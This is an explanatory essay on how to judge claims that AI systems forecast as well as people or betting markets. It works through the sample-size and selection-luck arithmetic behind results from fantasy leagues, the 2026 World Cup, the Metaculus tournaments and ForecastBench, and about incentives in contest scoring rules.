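Even the 6–3 split, the best case for the company, supports "better" over "equal" by at most 1.7 to 1. Averaged over all possible strengths of a better model, the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the result is no evidence either way. The true number of disagreements is probably well above nine, because a model that agreed with the market on 99% of games would hardly be a separate forecaster. The company also updates its record after every result, and a model equal to the market would be ahead about half the time.

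Crystl Labs writes that when its model disagreed with the market, the model was right more often. That is true of these 983 games, but the company would give better evidence that it will stay true by publishing a comparison of the model's and the market's probabilities. A scoring rule could then use the hundreds of games in which the model and the market backed the same team with different confidence.

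### Fantasy managers and their ranks

Fantasy Premier League is a season-long game in which people spend a budget of £100 million on 15 real soccer players and score points for what those players do in each round of matches. In the 2025/26 season, a specialised model from the company Scoreline.ai finished 67,829th among more than 13 million teams, roughly the top 0.5%, according to *15 лет опыта против собственного алгоритма. Ветеран фэнтези-футбола впервые проиграл машине* (Antipov, 2026), which recounts a Reuters story of 24 November. Will Thomas, who founded the company and has played for more than 15 years, lost to his algorithm for the first time.

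How well that rank would hold up depends on how closely managers' results in one season predict their results in the next. The closest evidence comes from daily fantasy contests, where Getty and colleagues found that skill and luck matter equally after about 5 to 40 contests, depending on the sport. If the same range applies to rounds of Fantasy Premier League, a 38-round season has a reliability of 49% to 88%. On a bell curve, the model finished about 2.6 standard deviations above average. A human manager with that result should expect to finish between the top 1% and the top 11% the next year.

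The range could be too optimistic, because managers keep most of their squad from one round to the next. One good purchase can therefore earn points in many rounds, so the rounds are not independent. The range could also be too pessimistic for a program, which does not come from the same population as the human managers. Several seasons from the same model would help most. Finishing in the top half is not much of an achievement, because many of the 13 million managers are casual players and some forget about their teams by winter.

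Logic's *Three Years Of Predicting Football with LLMs* describes a bot that plays ESPN's contest for picking the winners of NFL games. In its latest season, the bot beat 98.5% of about 250,000 people at picking against the spread, a handicap that bookmakers set to make each game close to even. If everyone in the contest had been guessing, about 3,750 people would still have finished that high. The bot has been near the top of the leaderboards for three years, which is more persuasive evidence of skill. A colleague who knows the sport well beat 99.7% of the field in the same season, but that is a single result and could owe more to luck.

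General-purpose chatbots have done less well than Scoreline.ai's model. The sports marketing company Scout Digital runs a contest in which it gives several chatbots the same instructions each week, and its staff enter most of their choices into Fantasy Premier League. After eight rounds of the 2026/27 season, the AI teams averaged 499 points, while the average participant had 502 and the leading thousand had about 75 more than the AI teams.

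Eight rounds are too few to tell whether the chatbots are worse than average. Suppose luck moves one team's score by 15 points in a typical round. Over eight rounds, luck would then move one team's total by about 42 points and the average total of seven independent teams by about 16. The chatbots were three points behind. A single team would need about 330 seasons to establish a deficit that small. Luck probably moves the chatbots' average by more than 16 points, because chatbots with the same instructions tend to choose the same players and then do well or badly together.

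The 75-point gap is much larger, and if it were all skill, one team could establish it in about 20 rounds. But if the leading thousand are the people with the most points so far, they were also among the luckiest, and some of their lead will disappear. The company also replaces the chatbots with newer versions during the contest, so the average does not describe any one of them.

Scout Digital also has a human control, a team that its co-founder Simon Gold manages without AI. Last season he finished well ahead of the chatbots, and this season they are nearly level with him. That could mean the chatbots have improved, that Gold has had a bad autumn, or both.

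RotoGraphs' *Humanity vs. the Robots* (2026), a fantasy baseball series on the website FanGraphs, is a similar contest. It began its second round in July after humanity narrowly lost the first. A single win is weak evidence that the robots are better, and the narrow margin makes it weaker.

Small samples are also a problem when forecasters rank players. *Beyond the Expert*, a paper by a Texas high school student named Jayanti, compared four statistical models with ESPN's preseason rankings for the 2025 NFL season. The models ranked quarterbacks and tight ends better, and ESPN did better with running backs. But the comparison included only 20 quarterbacks and 20 tight ends. With 20 players, the correlation between a worthless ranking and the actual one has a standard error of about 0.23, so the worse ranking can easily score higher in a single season.

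### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 World Cup had 104 matches, 40 more than in 2010, and several research groups and companies used it to test language models. It was an attractive test because the models could not have seen the results in their training data, but it gave them few matches to predict.

In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models with web search for predictions before every match. On average the models got 63.9% of the results right, the same as backing the bookmaker's favourite every time, and they usually picked the favourite. They picked too few draws, and they agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

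That agreement also reduces the amount of evidence. Six models and 104 matches make 624 picks, but if the results of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, those picks provide only as much information as about 125 independent ones. The standard error on the 63.9% is then more than 4 percentage points. A comparison of two models depends only on the matches that one got right and the other got wrong. If there were 15 of these, one model would have to win at least 12, a lead of nine, for the difference to be statistically significant.

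Small changes in the rules can matter as much as the differences between forecasters. The prediction company uanalyse rated the correct result most probable in 62 of the 104 matches, or 59.6%, counting the score after 90 minutes. Five knockout matches were level at that point and were decided later. If the company had counted those as correct, its score would have risen to 64.4%, from below the average of the six language models to above it.

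Forecasting the whole tournament in advance adds another kind of luck, because one early upset changes who plays whom in every later round. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) had ten AI assistants do this. Their overall ranking depended heavily on how the contest scored the knockout stage, and much less on how many matches they predicted correctly.

Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, used a better design for a short tournament. Four models competed with each other and the betting market. For each of the 104 matches, the models gave probabilities for a win, draw and loss and placed a virtual $100 bet. Probabilities reveal differences between models that pick the same winners, but by the York rule of thumb, the models' average Brier scores would still have to differ by about 0.02 to separate them.

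The Chinese company Alibaba invited the public to predict matches against its AI model, Qwen, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, which makes Kimi, offered a share of a trillion tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use, for correct predictions. China Daily's *World Cup predictions become new battleground for AI* (2026) gives Brazil's 1–1 draw with Morocco as an example of the models' limitations, because the major models had backed Brazil. If Brazil had a 60% chance of winning, a forecaster who knew that would also have backed Brazil, with a 40% chance of being wrong.

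### Why the closing price is a harder opponent

The closing price is the last set of odds before a game starts. To turn odds into probabilities, Wheatcroft takes the inverse of each outcome's odds and divides it by the sum of the inverses. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.80 on the home team, 3.60 on the draw and 4.50 on the away team, so a winning £1 bet on the home team returns £1.80. The inverses are 0.556, 0.278 and 0.222, which add up to 1.056. The 0.056 above 1 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.056 gives probabilities of 52.6%, 26.3% and 21.1%.

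Market prices combine many people's opinions, and a combined forecast gets a better Brier score than the individual forecasts do on average. Suppose one pundit gives a team a 50% chance of winning and another gives it 90%. If the team wins, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while the average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. If the team loses, they average 0.53 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. The combined forecast is better by 0.04 either way. People who are confident enough to bet heavily also have more influence on market prices, and prices move when news of an injury comes out.

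Jayanti cites a 2009 study of Germany's top soccer league by Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera, who found that betting odds and prediction markets were about equally accurate and that both consistently beat professional tipsters. A model that beats one tipster may therefore still be less accurate than the betting odds. The tipster's record may also be short, and a company that chooses its opponent can pick someone who has had a bad season. Market forecasts exist for thousands of games, so researchers can check how accurate they usually are before using them as a benchmark.

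Matching the market is much less impressive for a model that can search the web, because it can copy the odds. The player who finished second in the 2010 York contest, behind MacKay, had done that. A model that does the same will outperform most people without knowing anything about soccer. It has to beat the market to show that it has information of its own.

The comparison is fair only if both forecasts are made at about the same time, because the later one can use newer information. For example, a model that forecasts on Thursday will miss the team news reflected in Saturday's closing odds. The market also includes many professional gamblers who rely on statistical models, so a model that loses to it is not necessarily worse than an unaided person.

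Making money is harder than matching the market's accuracy, because a bettor also has to overcome the margin. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports a test by the start-up General Reasoning in which eight AI systems bet on a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. With the odds above, a bettor who knew no more than the market would lose about 5% of their stakes on average. If they placed one equal bet at roughly even odds on each of the season's 380 matches, the standard error of their return would also be about 5%, so around one in seven such bettors would finish the season with a profit. We should therefore expect a forecaster as good as the market to make a small loss over one season, and a small profit would not show that a model was better than the market.

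## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

Entrants in forecasting tournaments predict elections, wars, prices and product launches. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions on such subjects, and he found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes this history and recent attempts to compare superforecasters with AI systems.

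The evidence comes from open tournaments and matched comparisons. Anyone can enter an open tournament, which ranks the entrants. In a matched comparison, a chosen group of people and a chosen group of AI systems answer the same questions, and the result is the average difference between their scores.

### Placings in the Metaculus Cup

Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus holds a Cup in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, gives as examples who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran.

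The best AI placing in the Cup was 8th in summer 2025, 4th that fall (by the start-up Mantic) and 3rd in spring 2026 (by another start-up, Preseen). On 20 August 2026, about a week before the next Cup began, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. These standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but he describes Cup placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head competitions.

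Most people who enter the Cup answer only some of the questions, which makes a high rank look more impressive than it is. In fall 2025 Mantic came 4th out of more than 500 entrants, in the top 1%. But only 42 people forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them 4th place is roughly the top 10%. If those 42 were all equally skilled, each would have about a 10% chance of finishing in the top four. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's bots, which used a single model and a simple prompt, came 33rd. That put it in the top 3% of about 1,130 entrants, but below the middle of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

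People took the first two places in the spring Cup, but Alexander concluded from the results that people and AI were realistically in "a statistical dead heat". Fifty questions are certainly too few to show which of the leaders is more skilled, and also too few to show that they are equally skilled.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus also runs FutureEval, a series in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round. The bots answered 297 scored questions about events due between January and May. The professionals answered 99 of these, picked mostly at random, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

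Metaculus ranked all 173 bots using only questions that the professionals did not answer, and put the top ten on the bot team. Some of the ten had probably been lucky, but luck on one set of questions does not carry over to another. If Metaculus had instead picked the ten best bots on the 99 questions that bots and professionals both answered, the bots' luck would have counted as skill in the comparison with the professionals.

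Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot probability / professional probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. This is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the professionals give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score −15. If it does not, the comparison is between 40% and 30%, and the bots score +29. When the professionals' 70% is correct, the bots lose about 2 points on average.

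The table shows every season so far. The summer 2026 results come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval for that season is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935. The last column converts the average score into the extra probability that the professionals gave to what happened.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Professionals' extra probability |
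|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% |

The percentages are relative. When the bots gave an outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61% in the second quarter of 2025 and 50.6% in spring 2026.

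A lead as small as 1.25 points can reflect sizeable errors by the bots. Suppose every question is a 50–50 event and the professionals always forecast 50%. If the bots were off by 8 percentage points every time, they would score about 1.3 points a question less than the professionals.

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring, or about 63 of the 99. If each question were a coin toss, a given team would win 63 or more less than 1% of the time. The count therefore seems to show that the professionals were better. The average score does not, and it is the better guide because an overconfident team can win most questions and still have the worse average, like the sports forecaster who said 90% when the true chance was 70%. Wilson reports that many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins than the professionals' wins.

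Individual bots did worse than the team. In spring, the top bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, and nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with four in summer. The professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual scores partly reflected teamwork. Adding more bots did not help either. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.1.

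The same bot can also look much stronger in one kind of contest than in the other. When Metaculus ranked the professionals and bots together on the shared spring questions, Mantic's bot came 19th and laertes, the Cup's leader in August, was not in the top 20. Developers may have improved their bots since then, and Metaculus ranked by total score, which penalises a bot for missing questions.

### How many questions a 1.25-point lead needs

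The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for a sample of this size, gives a standard error of 1.82 points. Multiplying that by √99 gives the spread of the head-to-head score on a single question, which is about 18 points. The power formula for matches then gives the number of questions needed to detect a true lead of 1.25 points with 80% power:

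(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2²/1.25² ≈ 1,700

At about 100 questions a round, that would take 17 rounds. By then, developers would have replaced the bots many times. If the professionals' true lead was 1.25 points, the spring round had only about a 10% chance of detecting it. A round of that size can reliably detect a lead of about 5 points.

Confirming the summer lead of 0.26 points would take about 38,000 questions, even with the smaller spread seen in spring. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the round again had about 100 questions, the spread was about 32 points a question, nearly twice as large as in spring. A few questions on which the teams strongly disagreed could have caused the larger spread.

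The size of the spread depends on how much the teams disagree. Two teams with identical forecasts would score zero on every question, and luck would not affect the result. The spread was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and had fallen by the following spring, so the bots' forecasts had become much closer to the professionals'. The smaller spread made the comparison more precise, but the lead shrank even faster, so the lead became harder to detect.

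The same calculation shows that luck alone could explain the August lead in the Cup, which also adds up logarithmic scores. If two equally good entrants differ by 18 points on a typical question, luck will typically separate their totals by 18 × √50, or about 130 points, over 50 questions. Laertes led the best human by 40 points and the entrant in fifth place by 128. The true figure is probably higher than 130, because individual forecasts vary more than a team's median.

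### The change between 2025 and 2026

The evidence that the bots caught up is much stronger than the evidence about who is ahead now. The first four seasons have an average score of about −15, with an interval from −20 to −10, when more precise seasons are given more weight. The differences between those seasons are small enough to be luck, and Wilson notes that the true score could have been −15 throughout. The two 2026 seasons, weighted the same way, average −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. The improvement is about 14 points, almost five standard errors.

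The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots struggled when Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric ones in 2025. But the bot team also improved on yes-or-no questions alone, from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026, so the change in question types does not explain its improvement. The professionals were also improving. In 2025 they told Metaculus that working together had made them better, and they also use AI tools for research.

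A score near zero in a single round could come from a bot team that had long been level with the professionals, or from one that had just caught up and was about to overtake them. The earlier seasons favour the second explanation, since the bots were clearly behind a year earlier and their developers keep improving them. It is reasonable to expect that bots will eventually lead, but this is a forecast based on the trend, and neither 2026 round shows that it has happened.

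The trend also does not seem to be linear. The bot team gained about 19 points in the roughly nine months from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026. At that rate it would have been about 7 points ahead by summer, but it gained only 1 point from spring to summer. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.784 for that change, so it could easily be luck.

We should expect a slowdown near zero if the professionals are already fairly accurate. Suppose the true chance of each event is 50% and their forecasts are always off by 10 percentage points. A team that knew every true probability would beat them by only about 2 points a question. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 650 questions, or six or seven rounds. AI could therefore become the best possible forecaster on these questions without winning any single round convincingly.

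### Likely parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts that also includes superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Developers may give their systems search tools or extra training, or combine several models.

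In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in accuracy. The best came from Cassi AI, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

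The superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would trail them by at least as much as Cassi did 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. On a bell curve, a p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a deficit of about 1.1 standard errors, which is at most 1.8 times as likely if the superforecasters are better as it is if the two are equally good. This is very weak evidence that the superforecasters are better. The four results are also not independent, because the institute compared every system with the same human forecasts.

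Harford reports that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and the superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. If the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which fits these examples, the top AI systems and the superforecasters had Brier scores of about 0.0973 and 0.0967. Under the same assumptions as in the sports examples, detecting a difference that small would take more than 10,000 questions.

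The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different questions now. More questions would not fix this. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for how hard each set was, but the institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. If the adjustment makes the 2024 questions look slightly too easy or too hard, every new AI system gains or loses by the same amount. The p-values may not account for that error.

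### "Statistically indistinguishable" and "equal"

FutureEval illustrates why a statistically insignificant difference does not show equality. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9 against the professionals, and the confidence interval just included zero, so by the usual test the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. In the next two quarters the bots lost by 17.7 and 20.0 points, and both losses were significant. Fewer questions in a round would have made an insignificant result even more likely.

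The 2026 results are better evidence of near-equality because the intervals are narrower and centred close to zero. An equivalence test on the two 2026 rounds together would pass with a margin of 4 points either way and fail with a margin of 3. Many people would consider a 4-point margin too generous, because on 50–50 questions a team that is wrong by 14 percentage points every time scores only 4 points worse than a perfect team. If the teams are exactly equal, it would take about 2,800 questions to show that they are within 1 point of each other. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, and Wilson warns that the spring result should not be confused with a tie.

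The institute's phrase "likely parity" is therefore fair if it means that any remaining gap is small compared with the gap in 2025. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cites ForecastBench and a September report in *The Economist* about the Metaculus Cup. The claim that AI forecasters equal top humans is probably close to the truth, but the claim that they beat them rests mainly on Cup placings, and the matched comparisons have not yet shown a significant AI lead.

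### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed the ForecastBench announcement in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human side of the comparison has not been updated since July 2024, while developers have kept improving the AI systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally central to their method. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

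ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' predictions, which partly answers the second objection. Combining forecasts removes some individual errors even if the forecasters never talk to each other. But taking the median doesn't give the forecasters information that one of them would have shared with the rest, or news that arrived after they made their predictions.

FutureEval avoids both problems because its professionals answer current questions and can discuss them. Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus's earlier reports that the professionals had won every round by a large margin. Those reports were out of date within weeks, when Metaculus published the spring results in September with a lead of 1.25 points. The newer rounds weaken the argument that ForecastBench found near-parity only because its human forecasts were old. The superforecasters might still do better with teamwork,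 since Metaculus's professionals are a different group.

Good Judgment also criticises ForecastBench's market questions, which included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It argues that these are data questions, whereas its clients ask about new and poorly documented situations. If so, Cassi's lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgment about unusual events than the institute suggests. FutureEval has a related limit, since its questions all resolve within a few months.

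Copying is a more serious problem for the market questions. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. An entrant that copies the market can score very well, as in sports prediction. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that matches superforecasters on these questions may therefore have little information of its own. But GPT-4.5 is an old model, so we can't infer from its correlation how much the 2026 systems rely on prices.

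Good Judgment argues that superforecasters can add something to the market, and writes that its own have consistently beaten the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past decisions from November 2024 onward and found that it did about as well as the market. In September 2025, when the Fed cut rates, the superforecasters had given a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%.

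That one decision is very weak evidence, because the forecaster most confident in the likely outcome looks best whenever it happens. Even the whole record is limited evidence, because the Fed had only 13 scheduled meetings between November 2024 and April 2026, and the outcome of many was hardly in doubt.

Good Judgment would prefer a continuing competition in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would at least replace the 2024 forecasts.

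## How choosing the winner from many entrants misleads

A confidence interval for one entrant's skill assumes that someone chose the entrant before seeing the results. In tournaments, people usually focus on whoever finished first, who probably had better luck than most of the others.

### The best of 100 equal entrants

Suppose 100 programs each answer 100 questions, with a 60% chance of getting any question right. The standard error of a score is 4.9 points, so about 95 of the programs will score between 50% and 70%. The best score will be about 72% on average, or 2.5 standard errors above 60%. The 95% Wilson interval for a score of 72% runs from 63% to 80%, which excludes 60%, so the winner looks significantly better than the average entrant even though all 100 are equally skilled.

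The table gives the winner's lead over the average in standard errors. It assumes that the entrants' luck follows a bell curve and that one entrant's luck does not affect another's.

| Equal entrants | Winner's average lead | Lead that luck produces in only 5% of contests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The organisers should require a lead of 3.3 standard errors, or a score of about 76% in this example, to show that the winner of a 100-entrant contest is better than average.

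If the 100 programs are equally skilled, the winner's expected score on the next set of questions is 60%, the same as every other program's. If they differ in skill, the winner keeps part of its lead. Suppose skill and luck each have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the reliability is 50%. The best score then averages about 77%. Halving the winner's 17-point lead over the average gives an estimated skill of 69%, which is also its expected score next time. The most skilled of the 100 programs would average about 72%, so the winner is usually a different program.

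Shrinking the winner's score requires an estimate of the reliability, and it can give a badly wrong result for a program unlike the rest of the field. Testing the winner again on fresh questions avoids both problems, and Metaculus protected its bot team's results in a similar way. The second score has to be used alone, because averaging it with the first brings back half of the winner's lucky lead.

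### The prediction tournament paradox

In a large forecasting tournament, the most accurate forecasters can have almost no chance of winning. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had an error size between 0 and 30 percentage points, and each of their forecasts was randomly too high or too low by that amount. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

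Between two contestants, the more accurate one usually won. A perfect forecaster beat one with a 10-point error 87% of the time. But in the tournament of 300, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

Aldous explains this with a simpler case in which every event has a true probability of 50%. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster always scores 25. One who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with luck typically moving the score by about 1 point in either direction. The table extends the example to groups of 100 forecasters with the same typical error.

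| Typical error | Average score | Standard deviation from luck | Average best score among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 5 points | 25.3 | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| 10 points | 26.0 | 1.0 | 23.5 |
| 15 points | 27.3 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| 20 points | 29.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 |
| 30 points | 34.0 | 3.0 | 26.5 |

If 100 perfect forecasters enter, they all get the same score, so the chance of a lucky result is no higher than if one enters. Forecasters with moderate errors disagree with one another, and a few will happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. If ten forecasters with 10-point errors enter against one perfect forecaster, at least one of the ten will beat it about 77% of the time.

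With n questions and a typical error of σ, the average cost is nσ² and the best of 100 forecasters gains about 2.5σ√n from luck. The best score therefore comes from forecasters with an error of

σ ≈ 1.25/√n

For 100 questions, this is about 12.5 points, which corresponds to the 125th most accurate contestant in Aldous's field. It is about 18 points for 50 questions, roughly the number in a Metaculus Cup, and 4 points for 1,000 questions.

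The paradox is strongest when some contestants are nearly perfect. When Aldous made even the best contestants wrong by 10 or 15 points, the most accurate had the best chance of winning, but many winners still ranked lower in accuracy. He notes that his model treats contestants' errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers. Bots built on the same few language models probably share even more of their errors.

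There is also evidence that real tournaments can identify skilled forecasters. Aldous quotes a 2015 study of the superforecasters, whom Tetlock's project had selected for finishing near the top. They stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions over two more years, although one would have expected them to fall back toward the average. The project had put them into elite teams, which may have helped, but luck alone could not have kept them so accurate.

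### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Forecasters who know that only the top place counts can deliberately take more risk. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting 95% instead would make her win whenever it happens, which by her own estimate raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

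An honest forecaster can even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true chance of an event is 50%, and three people forecast 50%, 90% and 10%. Whether or not the event happens, one of the two extreme forecasts will be closer to the outcome than 50% and will win.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest for predicting college basketball on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. A contestant who is already ahead has the opposite incentive, to avoid risk. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay admits that he protected his lead in the 2010 York contest by giving more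 cautious probabilities than he had calculated.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if it picks a single winner without using chance. They propose a lottery instead. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example above, the first forecaster thinks she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so exaggerating no longer pays.

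The lottery makes the prize almost random, because even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n in a field of n, or 2% in a field of 100. For contests with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster is then almost certain to win. But Frongillo and colleagues calculate that the original guarantee needs on the order of a million questions for 100 forecasters. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 questions.

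Even that guarantee is loose, because a winner whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best could still be wrong by 30 percentage points on every question. Frongillo and colleagues tightened the calculation, but the lotteries still need at least about n log n questions for n forecasters. They also propose a rule that picks the winner at random, with chances that rise smoothly with total score. Under this rule, forecasters never gain by reporting a probability far from what they believe. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, the same rate as if everyone were honest and the highest score won.

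Organisers who only want to measure accuracy can more simply pay everyone in proportion to their score. MacKay recommends this for weather forecasters' bonuses. The contest is duller this way, and Witkowski and colleagues concede that one large prize attracts more publicity.

### Who returns to the top ten

If skill decided a tournament, the same names would keep appearing at the top. In July 2026, midway through the summer Metaculus Cup, Alexander compared its leaders with the top ten from spring. Two humans, Ben Shindel and MarcosO, and two bots, Mantic's and laertes, were among the leaders both times. Preseen's bot, which had come third in spring, had fallen to about 40th.

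Alexander gives the human repeat rate as 2 out of 10. But at least three of the top ten in spring were bots, so if he ranked humans and bots together, the rate was 2 out of at most 7.

If skill alone decided the ranking, all ten would return to the top ten, as long as they all entered again and nobody else improved. The number of repeats to expect from luck alone depends on how many entrants had a realistic chance. If the 54 who answered most of the spring questions were equally skilled and all returned, each would have a 19% (10/54) chance of making any given top ten. At least two of seven humans would then repeat 39% of the time, so the human result is close to what we would expect from luck alone.

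Adding the bots gives four repeaters out of ten. Pure luck would produce four or more about 7% of the time. The table shows how many repeaters to expect if skill explains part of the variation in results.

| Reliability of one season's results | Expected repeaters out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0% (pure luck) | 1.9 |
| 30% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 4.2 |
| 80% | 6.4 |
| 100% (pure skill) | 10 |

Four repeats out of ten is closest to what a reliability of 50% predicts, but ten places are too few for a good estimate. Even if reliability were 80%, four or fewer would repeat about one time in nine. The count may also understate skill, because the summer Cup was only half finished, some people may have skipped it, and new or improved bots could have taken their places. Metaculus could learn more from the same two seasons by correlating the scores of everyone who answered most of the questions in both.

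### A streak picked out of 57,421 games

Selection can also mislead when there is only one player. In November 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won 45 of 46 online games and drew the other. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, suggested that such streaks were suspicious. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, estimated from the players' ratings that Nakamura had about a 1 in 521 chance of doing that well in those 46 games.

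But Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site, and people noticed these 46 because he won nearly all of them. Rosenthal compares this to coin flips. The chance of 12 heads in 12 flips is 1 in 4,096, but in 10,000 flips a run of at least 12 heads turns up about 70% of the time.

Nakamura's least probable streak was a different one, a run of 41 games in 2020 that had a 1 in 6,943 chance. His record can be divided into 1,400 separate sets of 41 games, which gives about an 18% chance that at least one would go that well. That estimate is too low because a streak can start at any game. Rosenthal simulated the whole record 10,000 times, and 45% of the simulations contained a streak at least as improbable. Kramnik objected to mixing games with different time limits, but the figure was 46% when Rosenthal used only games with the most common limit.

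Rosenthal concludes that the streaks are no evidence of cheating. They are also not much evidence against it, because a player who cheated steadily would have a higher rating, which would make long streaks likely under the model. The chief executive of the site, Chess.com, asked for the analysis and supplied the data.

The number of chances matters just as much when an AI company reports a success. Alexander met the founder of a forecasting start-up who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone making fair bets with no special knowledge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money by that much. If the founder were the luckiest of a million gamblers, his result would be unremarkable. But there are far fewer than 57,000 start-ups building forecasting bots, so if his figures are right, luck is a poor explanation.

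A developer can also improve its chances of a high finish by entering several systems. If five systems are each as good as the average entrant and their results are independent, at least one will finish in the top 10% about 41% of the time. The Kaggle basketball contest allowed two entries per person, so a contestant could submit the same forecasts twice but give a different team a 100% chance of winning one close game in each entry. One entry was then sure to get that game right. Companies that privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best get a similar advantage.

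### AI placings in the AtCoder contests

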